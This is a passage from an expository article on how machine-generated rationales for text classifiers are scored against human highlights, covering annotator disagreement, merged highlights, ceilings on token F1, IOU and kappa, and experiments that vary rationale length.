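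Some of the disagreement is between demographic groups. In Jakobsen and colleagues' SST study, young Black annotators marked 25.1% of the words, while young white annotators marked 32.7%. Young Black annotators' highlights also matched those of other groups least well, perhaps partly because they were shorter. Rationales from 16 language models generally matched older and white annotators best. On average, token F1 was about 0.05 higher for the best-matched group than for the worst-matched group, and the overall score was 0.29. Each group had only 26 annotators for SST, so a few people who marked a lot or very little could shift a group's average.

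### Merging, and how a model can beat the annotators

Agreement between annotators is a useful reference level for a model's score. On Climate-Fever, Gemma 3 did best of Brandl and Eberle's four models, with a kappa of 0.24. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.36, so the model's score looks less poor than it does against the maximum of 1.

However, researchers usually score a model against a merged highlight, which is easier to match than any one person's. Suppose three annotators mark the earlier review, "The film starts slowly but is truly funny and deeply moving." All three mark "funny" and "moving", and each adds a different third word: "truly", "deeply" or "film". Any two annotators share two of their three words, so their token F1 is 0.67. A majority vote removes the three extra words, so a model that returns "funny, moving" gets a perfect score.

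The size of this effect depends on the number of annotators. Let r be the correlation between two people's marks. If their individual quirks are independent, the average marks of m people have a correlation with the average marks of another m people of

$R_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to calculate how much more reliable a test becomes when it is longer. With r = 0.3, it gives 0.56 for groups of three and 0.89 for groups of 18. Sullivan and colleagues found similar correlations across their six instructions, from 0.56 to 0.65 for groups of three and from 0.91 to 0.95 for groups of 18.

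A model that reproduced exactly what such annotators have in common would have a correlation with the average marks of three people equal to the square root of R₃, or 0.75. Two people have a correlation of only 0.3 with each other, but the fairer comparison is between one person and the average of three others, which would be about 0.41. The model would still score higher, but only because its marks lack individual variation, and it would not necessarily explain anything better than a person could.

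In the hate speech study by Muscato and colleagues, a model may really have matched the human highlights better than the annotators matched each other. On HateXplain, a set of English posts with three annotators each, the IOU between annotators was 0.35, which corresponds to a token F1 of roughly 0.52, and the best model scored 0.681. On the Portuguese dataset, which has only two annotators per comment, the annotators agreed more closely, with an IOU of 0.67 (a token F1 of about 0.80), and the best model scored 0.745. The models' training data included human highlights, so they could learn the patterns that annotators had in common.

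Adding annotators doesn't remove effects that all of them share, such as those of the highlighting method. In Sullivan and colleagues' study, the highlights of 18 people who could drag the mouse had a correlation of only 0.76 with those of 18 people who had to click single words, compared with 0.91 or more between groups that differed only in their instructions.

The merging rule also affects h. Keeping every word that anyone marked gives the longest highlight, while requiring a majority can leave nothing if three people choose three different phrases. With two annotators, a cutoff of one half is ambiguous because a word that only one of them marked falls exactly at the cutoff. Depending on whether the rule keeps such words, the highlight contains every word that either person marked or only the words that both marked.

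### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers can avoid a cutoff if they score each word by the share of annotators who marked it. With three annotators, the possible scores are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Kamp and colleagues used these scores for e-SNLI and broke ties in the ranking at random. Ties are common because there are only four possible scores.

Muscato and colleagues tested whether graded highlights are better for training and evaluating hate speech classifiers. Of their three agreement scores, only AUPRC uses the grades, giving more weight to a word that all three annotators marked than to a word that only one marked. They also used graded versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which weaken each token's numerical representation in proportion to its score in the model's rationale instead of deleting the token.

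They conclude that both kinds of measure generally favour graded highlights or other ways of keeping minority choices, but the detailed results are more mixed. The table gives results for a classifier trained jointly to label posts and to match its attention weights to human highlights. The graded rows are for the version with the best token F1.

| Dataset | Training data | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
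|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| English | Graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Portuguese | Majority | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Portuguese | Graded | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Graded data slightly improved two measures in English but worsened all three in Portuguese. The Portuguese annotators agreed more (an alpha of 0.62, compared with 0.49 in English), so there was less disagreement to preserve. In some cases, the training objective mattered more than the grading. Another graded version of the English classifier had a token F1 of only 0.474. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so the small differences may be noise. The graded versions also had both graded labels and graded highlights, so it is hard to tell which caused the differences.

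### Evidence for a label

Annotators mark the words they consider evidence for a label, usually without seeing the model's output or rationale. So even perfectly consistent highlights would not measure how convincing the rationale is. If the model chose a different label, the highlights don't support the answer that the rationale is meant to explain.

Annotators can also highlight the same words but reach opposite conclusions. In one of Jiang and colleagues' sentence pairs, the first sentence describes a manipulator who devised a metaphor, and the second says the manipulator created a simile. Three annotators highlighted only "metaphor" and "simile". One decided that the second sentence was true because all metaphors are similes, another that it was false because they are different things, and the third that it could be either. A model rationale with those two words would match all three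 annotators' highlights perfectly, but a reader couldn't tell from it which answer the model gave or why. Jiang and colleagues also asked annotators for written rationales, which mentioned only 57% of the words the same people had highlighted.

Highlights also normally leave out evidence against the label. When Sullivan and colleagues asked people to mark this evidence, the median person marked another 3.5% to 4.8% of the text. In a positive review, a critic might admit that a film starts slowly. A model's rationale that included "slowly" would lose precision when compared with the human highlights, but some readers might well find it more convincing because it included the weakness.

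When people rate rationales directly, the wording of the question matters. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate a model's rationales for 40 posts from 1 to 5. They defined the top score for plausibility as a close match with what a human would select, so the raters were partly judging overlap. The raters also didn't agree much. For one sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two gave the rationale a 4, and the others gave it a 3, a 2 and a 1.

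## How much does shortening lower the score by arithmetic alone?

A rationale with fewer tokens than people highlighted must miss some of the highlighted tokens, however well its own are chosen, and agreement scores count those misses as errors. For example, if people highlighted h = 30 tokens in a text of n = 100, and a rationale consists of k = 10 of those highlighted tokens, its precision is perfect but its recall is only 0.33, so its token F1 is 0.50.

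### The highest possible score

A rationale of k tokens can match at most k human highlights. When k is no larger than h, putting t = k into the formulas for token F1 and IOU gives their ceilings:

$\text{token F1} \le \frac{2k}{k+h} \qquad \text{IOU} \le \frac{k}{h}$

If a rationale has length k = 10 and the human highlights have length h = 30, the F1 can be at most 0.50 and the IOU at most 0.33. These limits depend only on the ratio of k to h. A rationale half as long as the human highlights can reach at most an F1 of 0.67 and an IOU of 0.50, and one a tenth as long can reach at most 0.18 and 0.10.

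The same limit applies beyond rationales. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, proved that if recall can't exceed r, then F1 can't exceed 2r/(1 + r). For a short rationale, r is k/h, which gives the formula above. Kumar's models assigned topic labels to legal documents, choosing from a shortlist of 32 labels per document. The shortlists contained only 31.2% of the correct labels, so even a model that made no mistakes would have had an F1 below 0.48.

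The ceiling also falls if k stays the same and people highlight more. In ERASER's film reviews, which average 774 tokens, the original annotators marked about 7% of the text in the validation set. They may not have marked all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for another 50 reviews, and these covered 19% of the text. In an average-length review, those shares come to about 58 and 148 tokens. A 40-token rationale with no wrong words could score 0.82 against the first set of highlights and 0.43 against the second.

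For IOU-F1, the maximum possible score can drop abruptly to zero as the rationale gets shorter. If the 30 highlighted tokens form one unbroken passage, ten correct tokens score zero, because a match requires more than 15 correct tokens in a row.

### If precision stays the same

Most rationales also include some words that people didn't highlight. If a share p of the rationale's tokens are correct, then t = pk and

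$\text{token F1} = \frac{2pk}{k+h} = p \times \frac{2k}{k+h}$

For a rationale no longer than the human highlights, F1 is therefore precision times the ceiling. If precision stays constant while the rationale grows, F1 rises with every added token until the rationale contains all h human highlights.

The table shows this for the 100-token text. In the first set of scores, 70% of the tokens are correct at every length. In the second, the tokens are selected at random, so 30% are correct on average.

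| k | F1 (70% correct) | IOU | Kappa | F1 (random) | IOU | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0 |

Between 10 and 40 tokens, F1 more than doubles and IOU triples, although 70% of the highlighted words are correct at every length. A researcher who compared a 10-token rationale from one model with a 30-token rationale from another would see F1 scores of 0.35 and 0.70, and might conclude that the second model is much better at finding the right words.

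F1 equals precision only at k = 30. Sumpter (2023) points out in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* that precision and recall are equal exactly when the number of selected items matches the number of correct items, and F1 then has the same value. F1 is lower than precision for shorter rationales and can be higher for longer ones. At k = 40, for example, the rationale includes 28 of the 30 human highlights, so its recall is 0.93 and its F1 is 0.80.

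Muscato and colleagues treat brevity as a separate quality, reporting the share of tokens that are in the rationale as "complexity", where a lower value means a more concise rationale. Shortening a rationale at constant precision would improve its complexity score and lower its F1.

### Random words

The random columns show the same curve with p = h/n. Selecting more tokens at random adds no information about which tokens matter, but it raises F1 from 0.15 to 0.34. Forty random tokens score almost the same as ten tokens of which seven are correct.

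Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that this increase never stops. A classifier that knows nothing about the items gets its best expected F1 by selecting all of them. For a text, that means highlighting everything, which gives a precision of h/n, a recall of 1 and

$\text{token F1} = \frac{2h}{n+h}$

Marking all 100 tokens of the text as the rationale scores 60/130 = 0.46. A ten-token rationale with nine correct tokens scores slightly less, 18/40 = 0.45.

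The token F1 for highlighting everything varies a lot between datasets because it depends on how much of the text people highlighted. On CoS-E, where human highlights cover about 27% of a short question, it would be roughly 0.4. That is higher than the 0.331 scored by one of the select-then-predict models that DeYoung and colleagues trained on human highlights. On their long medical articles, where human highlights cover little more than 1% of the text, it would be about 0.03.

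Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, measured a random baseline on real texts. For each text, they selected as many tokens as people had highlighted. Random scores gave an F1 of 0.312 on film reviews, close to the 0.30 in the table, and 0.222 on abstracts of biology papers. LIME's F1 of 0.273 on the same abstracts is therefore only slightly better than chance, corresponding to a kappa of about 0.07.

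A similar effect appears when researchers compare two attribution methods with each other. Kamp and colleagues note that agreement generally rises as k approaches n, the number of tokens in the sentence. Both selections grow with k, and at k = n both contain every token, so agreement is perfect however different the two rankings are.

### Why kappa has a ceiling too

Cohen's kappa removes the reward for random words, whose expected kappa is zero at any length, but it doesn't solve the problem of short rationales.

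For ten correct tokens in the 100-token text, the correction for chance, c, is 2 × 10 × 30/100 = 6. Subtracting it from the numerator and denominator of token F1 gives

$\kappa = \frac{20 - 6}{40 - 6} = 0.41$

This kappa is lower than the F1 ceiling of 0.50. Correcting for chance can only reduce an imperfect F1, so it can't compensate for a short rationale. If the same 30 highlights and 10 correct tokens came from a 40-token text, kappa would be 0.20, and in a very long text it would approach 0.50.

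The reason is easier to see by counting disagreements. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) recommends reading kappa as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The ten-token rationale disagrees with people on 20 tokens, all of them words it left out. A random rationale of the same length would be expected to disagree on 34, so kappa is 1 − 20/34 = 0.41. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it counts the omission of a word people selected as a disagreement whether the model scored the word as unimportant or the length limit left no room for it.

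Vanbelle and colleagues' example has the same structure. Two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rates. One calls six of them abnormal, and the other calls the same six and three more abnormal. The second obstetrician would dispute nothing on the shorter list, but F1 is 0.80, IOU is 0.67 and kappa is 0.69.

Medical statisticians call this limit maximum kappa, the highest value possible given how many items each side marked. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) calculated it in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* for two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs should not breed. One vet ruled out two dogs and the other ruled out seven. The vets' kappa was 0.18, which looks very poor on a scale up to 1, but with those totals it could not have been higher than 0.41.

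Dividing a score by the maximum possible at that length would cancel the effect of length, at least for rationales no longer than the human highlights. For the rationales with 70% correct tokens, kappa divided by its maximum is 0.57 at k = 10, 20 and 30. F1 divided by its maximum is 0.70 at all three lengths, which equals the precision. But this division also removes any penalty for missing words that humans highlighted.

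### When a longer rationale scores lower

Longer is not always better for F1. Suppose a rationale has k tokens, t of them correct, and the next token has a probability q of being a human highlight. Adding it raises the expected F1 if

$\frac{2(t+q)}{k+h+1} > \frac{2t}{k+h}$

which simplifies to

$q > \frac{t}{k+h} = \frac{\text{token F1}}{2}$

A token is worth adding if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1, a rule Lipton and colleagues derived for classifiers in general. Since F1 can't exceed 1, a token that is more likely than not to be correct is always worth adding. The condition for IOU is the same except that the denominator is k + h + 1 instead of k + h.

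The lower the current score, the easier the condition is to meet. This explains the odd result for the rationale with nine correct tokens out of ten. Its F1 is 0.45, so the next token must have a chance above 0.225 of being correct to raise the score. Humans highlighted 21 of the other 90 tokens, so a random one has a chance of 0.233, and padding the rationale with random tokens would raise its score very slightly. If all ten tokens were correct, the next token would need a chance above 0.25, but a random one would have only 0.22, so padding would lower the score.

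The rule also makes a token's value depend on the rest of the selection. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being correct. It is worth selecting if every other item has a lower chance, but not if there are many items with a 50% chance. Selecting all of those gives an F1 of about 0.67, which raises the minimum chance required to 33%.

A longer rationale can therefore score lower for two reasons. One is that the ranking gets worse further down. Suppose an attribution method's first ten tokens include nine human highlights, the next ten include seven, the next ten four, and the next ten two. F1 rises from 0.45 at k = 10 to 0.64 at k = 20 and 0.67 at k = 30, then falls to 0.63 at k = 40, because only 20% of the last ten tokens are correct, less than the 33% needed to keep F1 from falling. If the ranking got worse more quickly, F1 would peak before k = 30.

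The other reason is that the human highlights run out. Once k is larger than h, the ceilings become

$\text{token F1} \le \frac{2h}{k+h} \qquad \text{IOU} \le \frac{h}{k}$

and both fall as k grows. A perfect ranking peaks exactly at k = h. With 70% precision, the peak comes later, because the rationale needs about 43 tokens to collect all 30 human highlights. F1 is then 0.82. Every further token is wrong, and F1 drops to 0.67 at k = 60, which is also the ceiling for a rationale of 15 tokens. A rationale twice as long as the human highlights has the same maximum F1 as one half as long.

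Kappa is stricter about extra tokens. By the same reasoning, another token raises it only if

$q > \frac{h}{n} + \kappa\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{h}{n}\right)$

A random selection has an expected kappa of zero, and adding another random token, which has an h/n chance of being correct, leaves it at zero. For the 30-token rationale with 21 correct tokens, the next token must have more than a 41% chance of being correct to raise expected kappa, compared with 35% for F1. Adding a token with a 38% chance would therefore raise expected F1 but lower expected kappa, so whether a longer rationale scores better can depend on the measure.

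An average over many lengths includes both short rationales and overlong ones, so even a perfect ranking can't score 1. Brinner and Zarrieß report such an average over 19 lengths, from 5% to 95% of the text. In the 100-token example, a perfect ranking would average 0.67 and a random one 0.34. In their film review results, averaging narrowed the gap between good and bad rankings. With k matched to the human highlights, a model trained on human highlights scored 0.626 and a random ranking scored 0.312. Averaged over all lengths, they scored 0.514 and 0.326.

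### Where arithmetic stops

Suppose a researcher shortens the 30-token rationale, which has an F1 of 0.70, to ten tokens. Even if all ten are correct, the formula limits F1 to 0.50, so the score falls by at least 0.20. To keep a score of 0.70, the rationale would need at least 17 tokens, even with no mistakes.

How much further the score falls depends on the model. If the ten remaining tokens are no more accurate than the original 30, F1 falls to 0.35. If the method ranks its best words first, F1 will be between 0.35 and 0.50, and if it ranks poor words first, F1 could fall below 0.35. No formula can predict a real model's precision at each length, so finding it requires experiments that vary k and measure precision and recall separately.

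The formulas also don't measure what the words convey, because they treat the 30 highlighted tokens as interchangeable. If a review makes the same complaint three times, ten of those tokens might be enough to convey it. A different ten might be fragments of phrases, such as "good" without the "never" before it. Both rationales would have an F1 of 0.50, and only readers could show whether one is more convincing.

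## What do experiments that vary the length find?

An ideal experiment on rationale length would keep the texts and the human highlights fixed, change k, and report precision and recall separately. Few studies do all of this, but several come close. In some, longer rationales agree better with the human highlights, and in others shorter ones do.

### Agreement at a fixed length

Kamp and colleagues used e-SNLI to test the effect of k. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, ten times with different random seeds to label the sentence pairs, and kept the version whose token scores were most typical. They scored the tokens with six attribution methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and a variant of each gradient method that multiplies the gradient by the token's numerical representation. Each token's human score was the share of the three annotators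 who had highlighted it.

Their measure, agreement@k, starts from the relevance r(w) of each token, the share of the compared selections that include it:

$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_w r(w)}{\text{number of tokens with } r(w) > 0}$

Tokens that no method selects don't count, so agreement about unimportant words can't raise the score. Suppose two methods each select four tokens and have two in common. The two shared tokens have a relevance of 1 and the other four have 0.5, so agreement is (2 + 2)/6 = 0.67. For any two selections, the measure equals (1 + IOU)/2, so selections with nothing in common still score 0.5, and an agreement of 0.61 corresponds to an IOU of only 0.22.

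To compare a method's selections with people's, Kamp and colleagues also took the top k tokens from the human scores. This gives both selections the same length and removes the ceiling on agreement for short rationales. But longer selections overlap more by chance. For a 21-token input, the average length in e-SNLI, two random selections would have an average agreement of about 0.52 at k = 1, 0.56 at k = 4 and 0.66 at k = 10.

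Agreement with people generally rose with k. LIME and SHAP agreed with people fairly well at short lengths, while the gradient methods needed more tokens to reach a similar level. Some of the rise must be due to chance, because agreement would also rise for randomly selected tokens. Differences between methods at the same k are more informative, because the chance level is the same for all of them.

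### Letting the scores set the length

A fixed k may separate two tokens with almost equal scores, or include tokens that barely matter. Kamp and colleagues therefore let the scores determine the length of each rationale, using an idea from event detection in time series. They selected a token if it was a peak, meaning that it met two conditions:

1. Its score is higher than the scores of the tokens immediately before and after it.
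2. Its score is higher than the mean for the whole input.

The length k is the number of peaks. Here are some invented scores for the film review from earlier:

| The | film | starts | slowly | but | is | truly | funny | and | deeply | moving | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The mean is 0.15. "Film", "slowly", "funny" and "moving" all score higher than their neighbours, but "film" is below the mean, so the rationale is "slowly, funny, moving" and k = 3. Top-k selection at the same length would give "funny, moving, truly". "Truly" scores higher than "slowly", but peak detection skips it because it is next to "funny".

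On e-SNLI, this procedure selected an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while people had highlighted about 4. The table shows how much the procedure improved agreement between attribution methods compared with a fixed k. Each figure is a sum over a method's comparisons with the others.

| Fixed k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
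| Integrated Gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.00 |

These gains in agreement between methods are small and vanish at longer fixed lengths. For agreement with people, Kamp and colleagues concluded that peak detection did about as well as setting k to the human average. Peak detection is therefore useful when nobody has collected human highlights, but it doesn't make the rationales more plausible.

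Even the small gains may come from longer rationales. A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), shuffled each method's scores within each input and compared the new peaks with the original ones. Integrated Gradients agreed slightly more with its own shuffled scores (0.60) than with the other five methods (0.58 to 0.59). Gradient × input had an agreement of 0.59 with its shuffled scores and 0.56 to 0.60 with the other methods. These two methods had the most peaks, so they overlapped most by chance.

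The follow-up therefore proposes comparing each peak with the mean of the positive scores only. This raises the cutoff and reduces the average length to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens for all six methods. Each method then agrees with the others more than with its own shuffled scores. Overall, a badly chosen length seems to cause some of the disagreement when k is 1 or 2, but little when k is close to the number of tokens people highlight.

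Variable lengths have no consistent advantage in hate speech detection either. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to match human highlights on posts in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They compared rationales of a fixed length k, from 3 to 25 tokens, with rationales selected by a score cutoff, which lets the length vary. The table gives token F1.

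| Method | English, fixed k | English, cutoff | Hinglish, fixed k | Hinglish, cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The cutoff did better for three of the four methods in English and for none in Hinglish. The choice of method usually mattered more than the choice of length rule.

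*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) treats F1 as a lower bound on plausibility, because another way of selecting tokens might score higher. It treats AUPRC as an upper bound, as if the tokens had been selected in the best possible way. The upper bound is only a rule of thumb, because AUPRC can be lower than F1. Rationale A in the earlier example had an F1 of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.88.

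### From 10 to 50% of the text

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement at five rationale lengths for much larger models. Its main question was how a model's explanations change when engineers remove attention layers, the parts that combine information from different tokens, to reduce the computation needed to run it. The study used five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, two versions of Llama and two of Qwen-3. The eight datasets included science questions, yes/no questions, sentence pairs, tweets and film reviews. LIME and Kernel SHAP, another version of SHAP, scored the tokens, and the rationales were the top-scoring 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%.

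Humans highlighted only 184 different texts, 23 per dataset. Four annotators each marked eight texts per dataset, three that all of them marked and five of their own. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.29 for the yes/no questions to 0.66 for the easier science questions. These figures are rough because each is based on only the three shared texts.

Precision was nearly the same at all five lengths, apart from isolated cases, while recall rose steadily. When precision is constant, recall is necessarily five times as high at 50% of the text as at 10%, and F1 rises too.

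Flat precision also implies that the rankings were not very good. If a method ranked the human highlights first, its precision would be highest at 10% and would fall as the highlights ran out. Suppose that people highlight 20 tokens in a 100-token text, so that random selection has an expected precision of 0.20. If a method's precision stays at p up to 50 tokens, its 50-token rationale contains 50p human highlights. There are only 20, so p can be at most 0.40. A ten-token rationale would then contain at most four human highlights and have an F1 of at most 0.27. In any text, precision that stays flat up to half the length can be at most twice the chance level.

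Tropeano and colleagues then removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from models with 32 or 36 layers. Agreement with people fell only slightly as more layers were removed, and the decline in F1 was clearest for the top 10% of tokens. Faithfulness changed much more. The table shows the LIME results for Mistral on tweets.

| Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
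| 0 | 0.457 | 0.214 | 0.464 |
| 4 | 0.434 | 0.238 | 0.448 |
| 8 | 0.484 | 0.268 | 0.221 |
| 12 | 0.536 | 0.077 | 0.265 |
| 16 | 0.490 | 0.064 | −0.108 |

After 12 layers were removed, accuracy was higher than at the start, but comprehensiveness had fallen by almost two thirds. Sufficiency improved over the same range, so the two measures give conflicting evidence on whether the rationales became less faithful. Tropeano and colleagues note that removing layers may lower the model's confidence, which would reduce both scores regardless of what the rationale contains.

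They suggest that agreement stays stable because removing layers mostly preserves the ranking of the tokens while changing how much the model relies on them. But they also found that the top tokens usually overlapped less with the original ones as more layers were removed. Flat precision may explain why this change in tokens didn't affect agreement. If humans are no more likely to have highlighted a token near the top of the ranking than one near the middle, swapping the two will not change the score on average.

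### When shorter rationales score higher

Longer rationales don't always have higher agreement scores. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports results for six select-then-predict models on beer reviews, with rationales of about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text. People had highlighted 18.5% of the text for appearance, 15.6% for aroma and 12.4% for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). The table gives results for Lei and colleagues' basic design.

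| Aspect | Length | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10% | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Appearance | 20% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Appearance | 30% | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Aroma | 10% | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Aroma | 21% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Aroma | 31% | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Palate | 9% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Palate | 20% | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Palate | 30% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

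For appearance, when the rationale grows from 10% to 20% of the review, precision stays almost the same, recall doubles, and F1 rises by nearly half. For aroma, precision drops sharply. In a review of average length, the 10% aroma rationale has about 13 tokens, ten of them correct, and the 20% one has about 26, with 11 or 12 correct. Doubling the length therefore adds about one correct token and 12 wrong ones. By the rule from the previous section, an extra token needed at least a 32% chance of being correct to raise F1, and these had about 9%.

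The other five models show a similar dependence on how much people highlighted:

- For appearance, F1 was higher at 20% than at 10% for all six models.
- For aroma, three models did better at 10% and three at 20%.
- For palate, four did better at 10%, and the two that did better at 20% had almost equal scores at both lengths. All six did worst at 30%.

The best of the three lengths thus tends to be the one closest to the human highlights, as the arithmetic would suggest.

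Each length in these comparisons required training a new model, so a 20% rationale isn't a 10% rationale with more tokens added. The results also come from a single random seed. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) trained the same basic design with five seeds at about 15% of the text. F1 for aroma averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the standard deviation for appearance was only 0.02. The drop from 0.64 to 0.50 for aroma could therefore be partly chance. The decline at 30% for palate is more convincing because all six models show it.

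*Breaking Free from MMI* also suggests why precision falls when a model has to pick more words. The experiment replaced some of the human highlights in aroma reviews with random tokens from the same review and fed the result to the trained predictor. Once about 60% of the tokens were real highlights, adding more improved the predictions only slowly. For example, either half of "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much" shows that the review is positive. Once one half is selected, training rewards the generator little for finding the other, so a model that must select more words may add irrelevant ones.

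Rationale length limits F1 even when a model selects words accurately. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) introduces a design that had a precision of 0.965 for appearance when it selected 10.4% of the text. Its F1 was only 0.70, but the highest possible F1 at that length is about 0.72. At 29% of the text, F1 was slightly higher, at 0.73, although precision had fallen to 0.59. F1 alone therefore slightly favors the longer rationales, even though about four in ten of their words are irrelevant. The best F1, 0.89, was at about 20% of the text, close to the share that humans marked.

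Short rationales can also score well when the human highlights are short. This was the case for the greedy rationales of Vafa and colleagues, whose annotators tried to choose the smallest sufficient set of words.

### Words and phrases

Agreement can also be lower because people often mark phrases, while attribution scores peak on single words. Suppose people highlight "truly funny and deeply moving" in the film review. The peaks "slowly, funny, moving" include only two of those five words, for an F1 of 0.50. Top-k selection at k = 3 scores 0.75 because it keeps "truly". But it would need k = 7 to include the whole phrase, since "slowly" and "film" both score higher than "and".

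Expanding each peak to the phrase around it would give "slowly", "truly funny" and "deeply moving" and raise F1 to 0.80, but the rationale would then have five tokens instead of three. Top-k selection at k = 5 would choose the same tokens in this example, so the gain comes entirely from the added length. A comparison between words and phrases needs to control for length.

Some evidence does favour phrases. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) measured importance in 30 examples by removing either single words or whole grammatical units. One annotator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the word scores and 0.66 with the phrase scores. The sample is small and the annotator was one of the researchers, but the difference is large. (Rank correlation doesn't require choosing k, so rationale length can't explain it.)

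*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared single tokens with interactions between two tokens or two phrases as explanations for fact-checking and natural language inference. Single tokens often agreed with people less than a random baseline did. Both kinds of interaction agreed with people better than single tokens did, so the use of phrases can't account for the whole improvement. But phrase interactions did worse on comprehensiveness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same trade-off and finds phrase interactions best on most other properties.

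The follow-up by Kamp and colleagues is the most direct test of whether methods disagree less when their selections are compared by phrase instead of by token. One of their examples, about shipyard workers unloading ships, has 13 tokens. No two methods selected the same top four tokens, and 12 of the 13 were selected by at least one method. But most methods picked at least one token from "are standing" and at least one from "are unloading". To measure this kind of agreement, Kamp and colleagues used a parser to divide each input into short phrases, about 15 for every 24 tokens. They counted a phrase as selected if a method selected at least one of its tokens.

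With peak detection, agreement between methods averaged 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, equivalent to IOUs of 0.22 and 0.38. Chance agreement was 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so most of the difference between tokens and phrases was not due to there being fewer phrases to choose from. However, Kamp and colleagues calculated the chance levels for four tokens, fewer than the methods typically selected, so the true margins over chance are probably smaller.

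Much of the disagreement between methods was about which word to select from a phrase. In 1,963 phrases such as "the man", with an article or similar word before a noun, plain gradients almost always selected the noun. In nearly half of those cases, gradient × input selected the first word. The two methods would then appear to disagree completely about the phrase, even though both had selected a word from it.

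Agreement with people stayed about the same, however. Kamp and colleagues suggest that agreement may already reach its limit at the level of tokens. Another possibility is that the human and attribution rationales for e-SNLI already had similar forms, so there was little mismatch to correct. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, e-SNLI annotators had to highlight individual words, whereas those for the hate speech dataset HateXplain highlighted phrases. The top four human tokens in e-SNLI fell in an average of 3.3 phrases, compared with 3.5 for the attribution methods, so people's choices were almost as scattered. The same experiment on HateXplain might well have a different result.

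The mismatch also affects some methods more than others. Integrated Gradients agreed much less with Chiang and Lee's phrase highlights than with their removal highlights, but the kappa for plain gradients stayed between 0.39 and 0.42 under all seven instructions. It was 0.42 for the examples that marked few words and 0.41 for those that marked whole phrases.

### Rationale length and text length

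Studies often vary the length of the text along with the length of the rationale, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the score. Two random four-token selections would have an average agreement@4 of about 0.61 in a 12-token sentence, where four tokens are a third of the text, and 0.53 in a 40-token sentence, where they are a tenth. Kamp and colleagues call this effect sentence length bias. It could make a method look more plausible on one dataset than another just because the sentences are shorter.

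When the rationale length k is a percentage of the text, the number of words a reader sees can vary widely. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) describes a method that chooses a length for each text, up to a fixed maximum. Shortening the rationale by 4% of the text removed about one token in a dataset of short texts, while shortening it by 6% removed about 20 tokens in a dataset of long passages.

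Setting a rationale's length as a percentage of the text also doesn't keep the ratio of k to h constant, and that ratio determines the highest possible F1. In the datasets that Atanasova and colleagues used, people highlighted about half of each tweet but only 7% of each film review. A rationale containing 10% of the text would be far too short to match the human highlights in an average tweet and somewhat too long for those in an average film review, so its F1 could be at most 0.34 for the tweet and 0.80 for the review.

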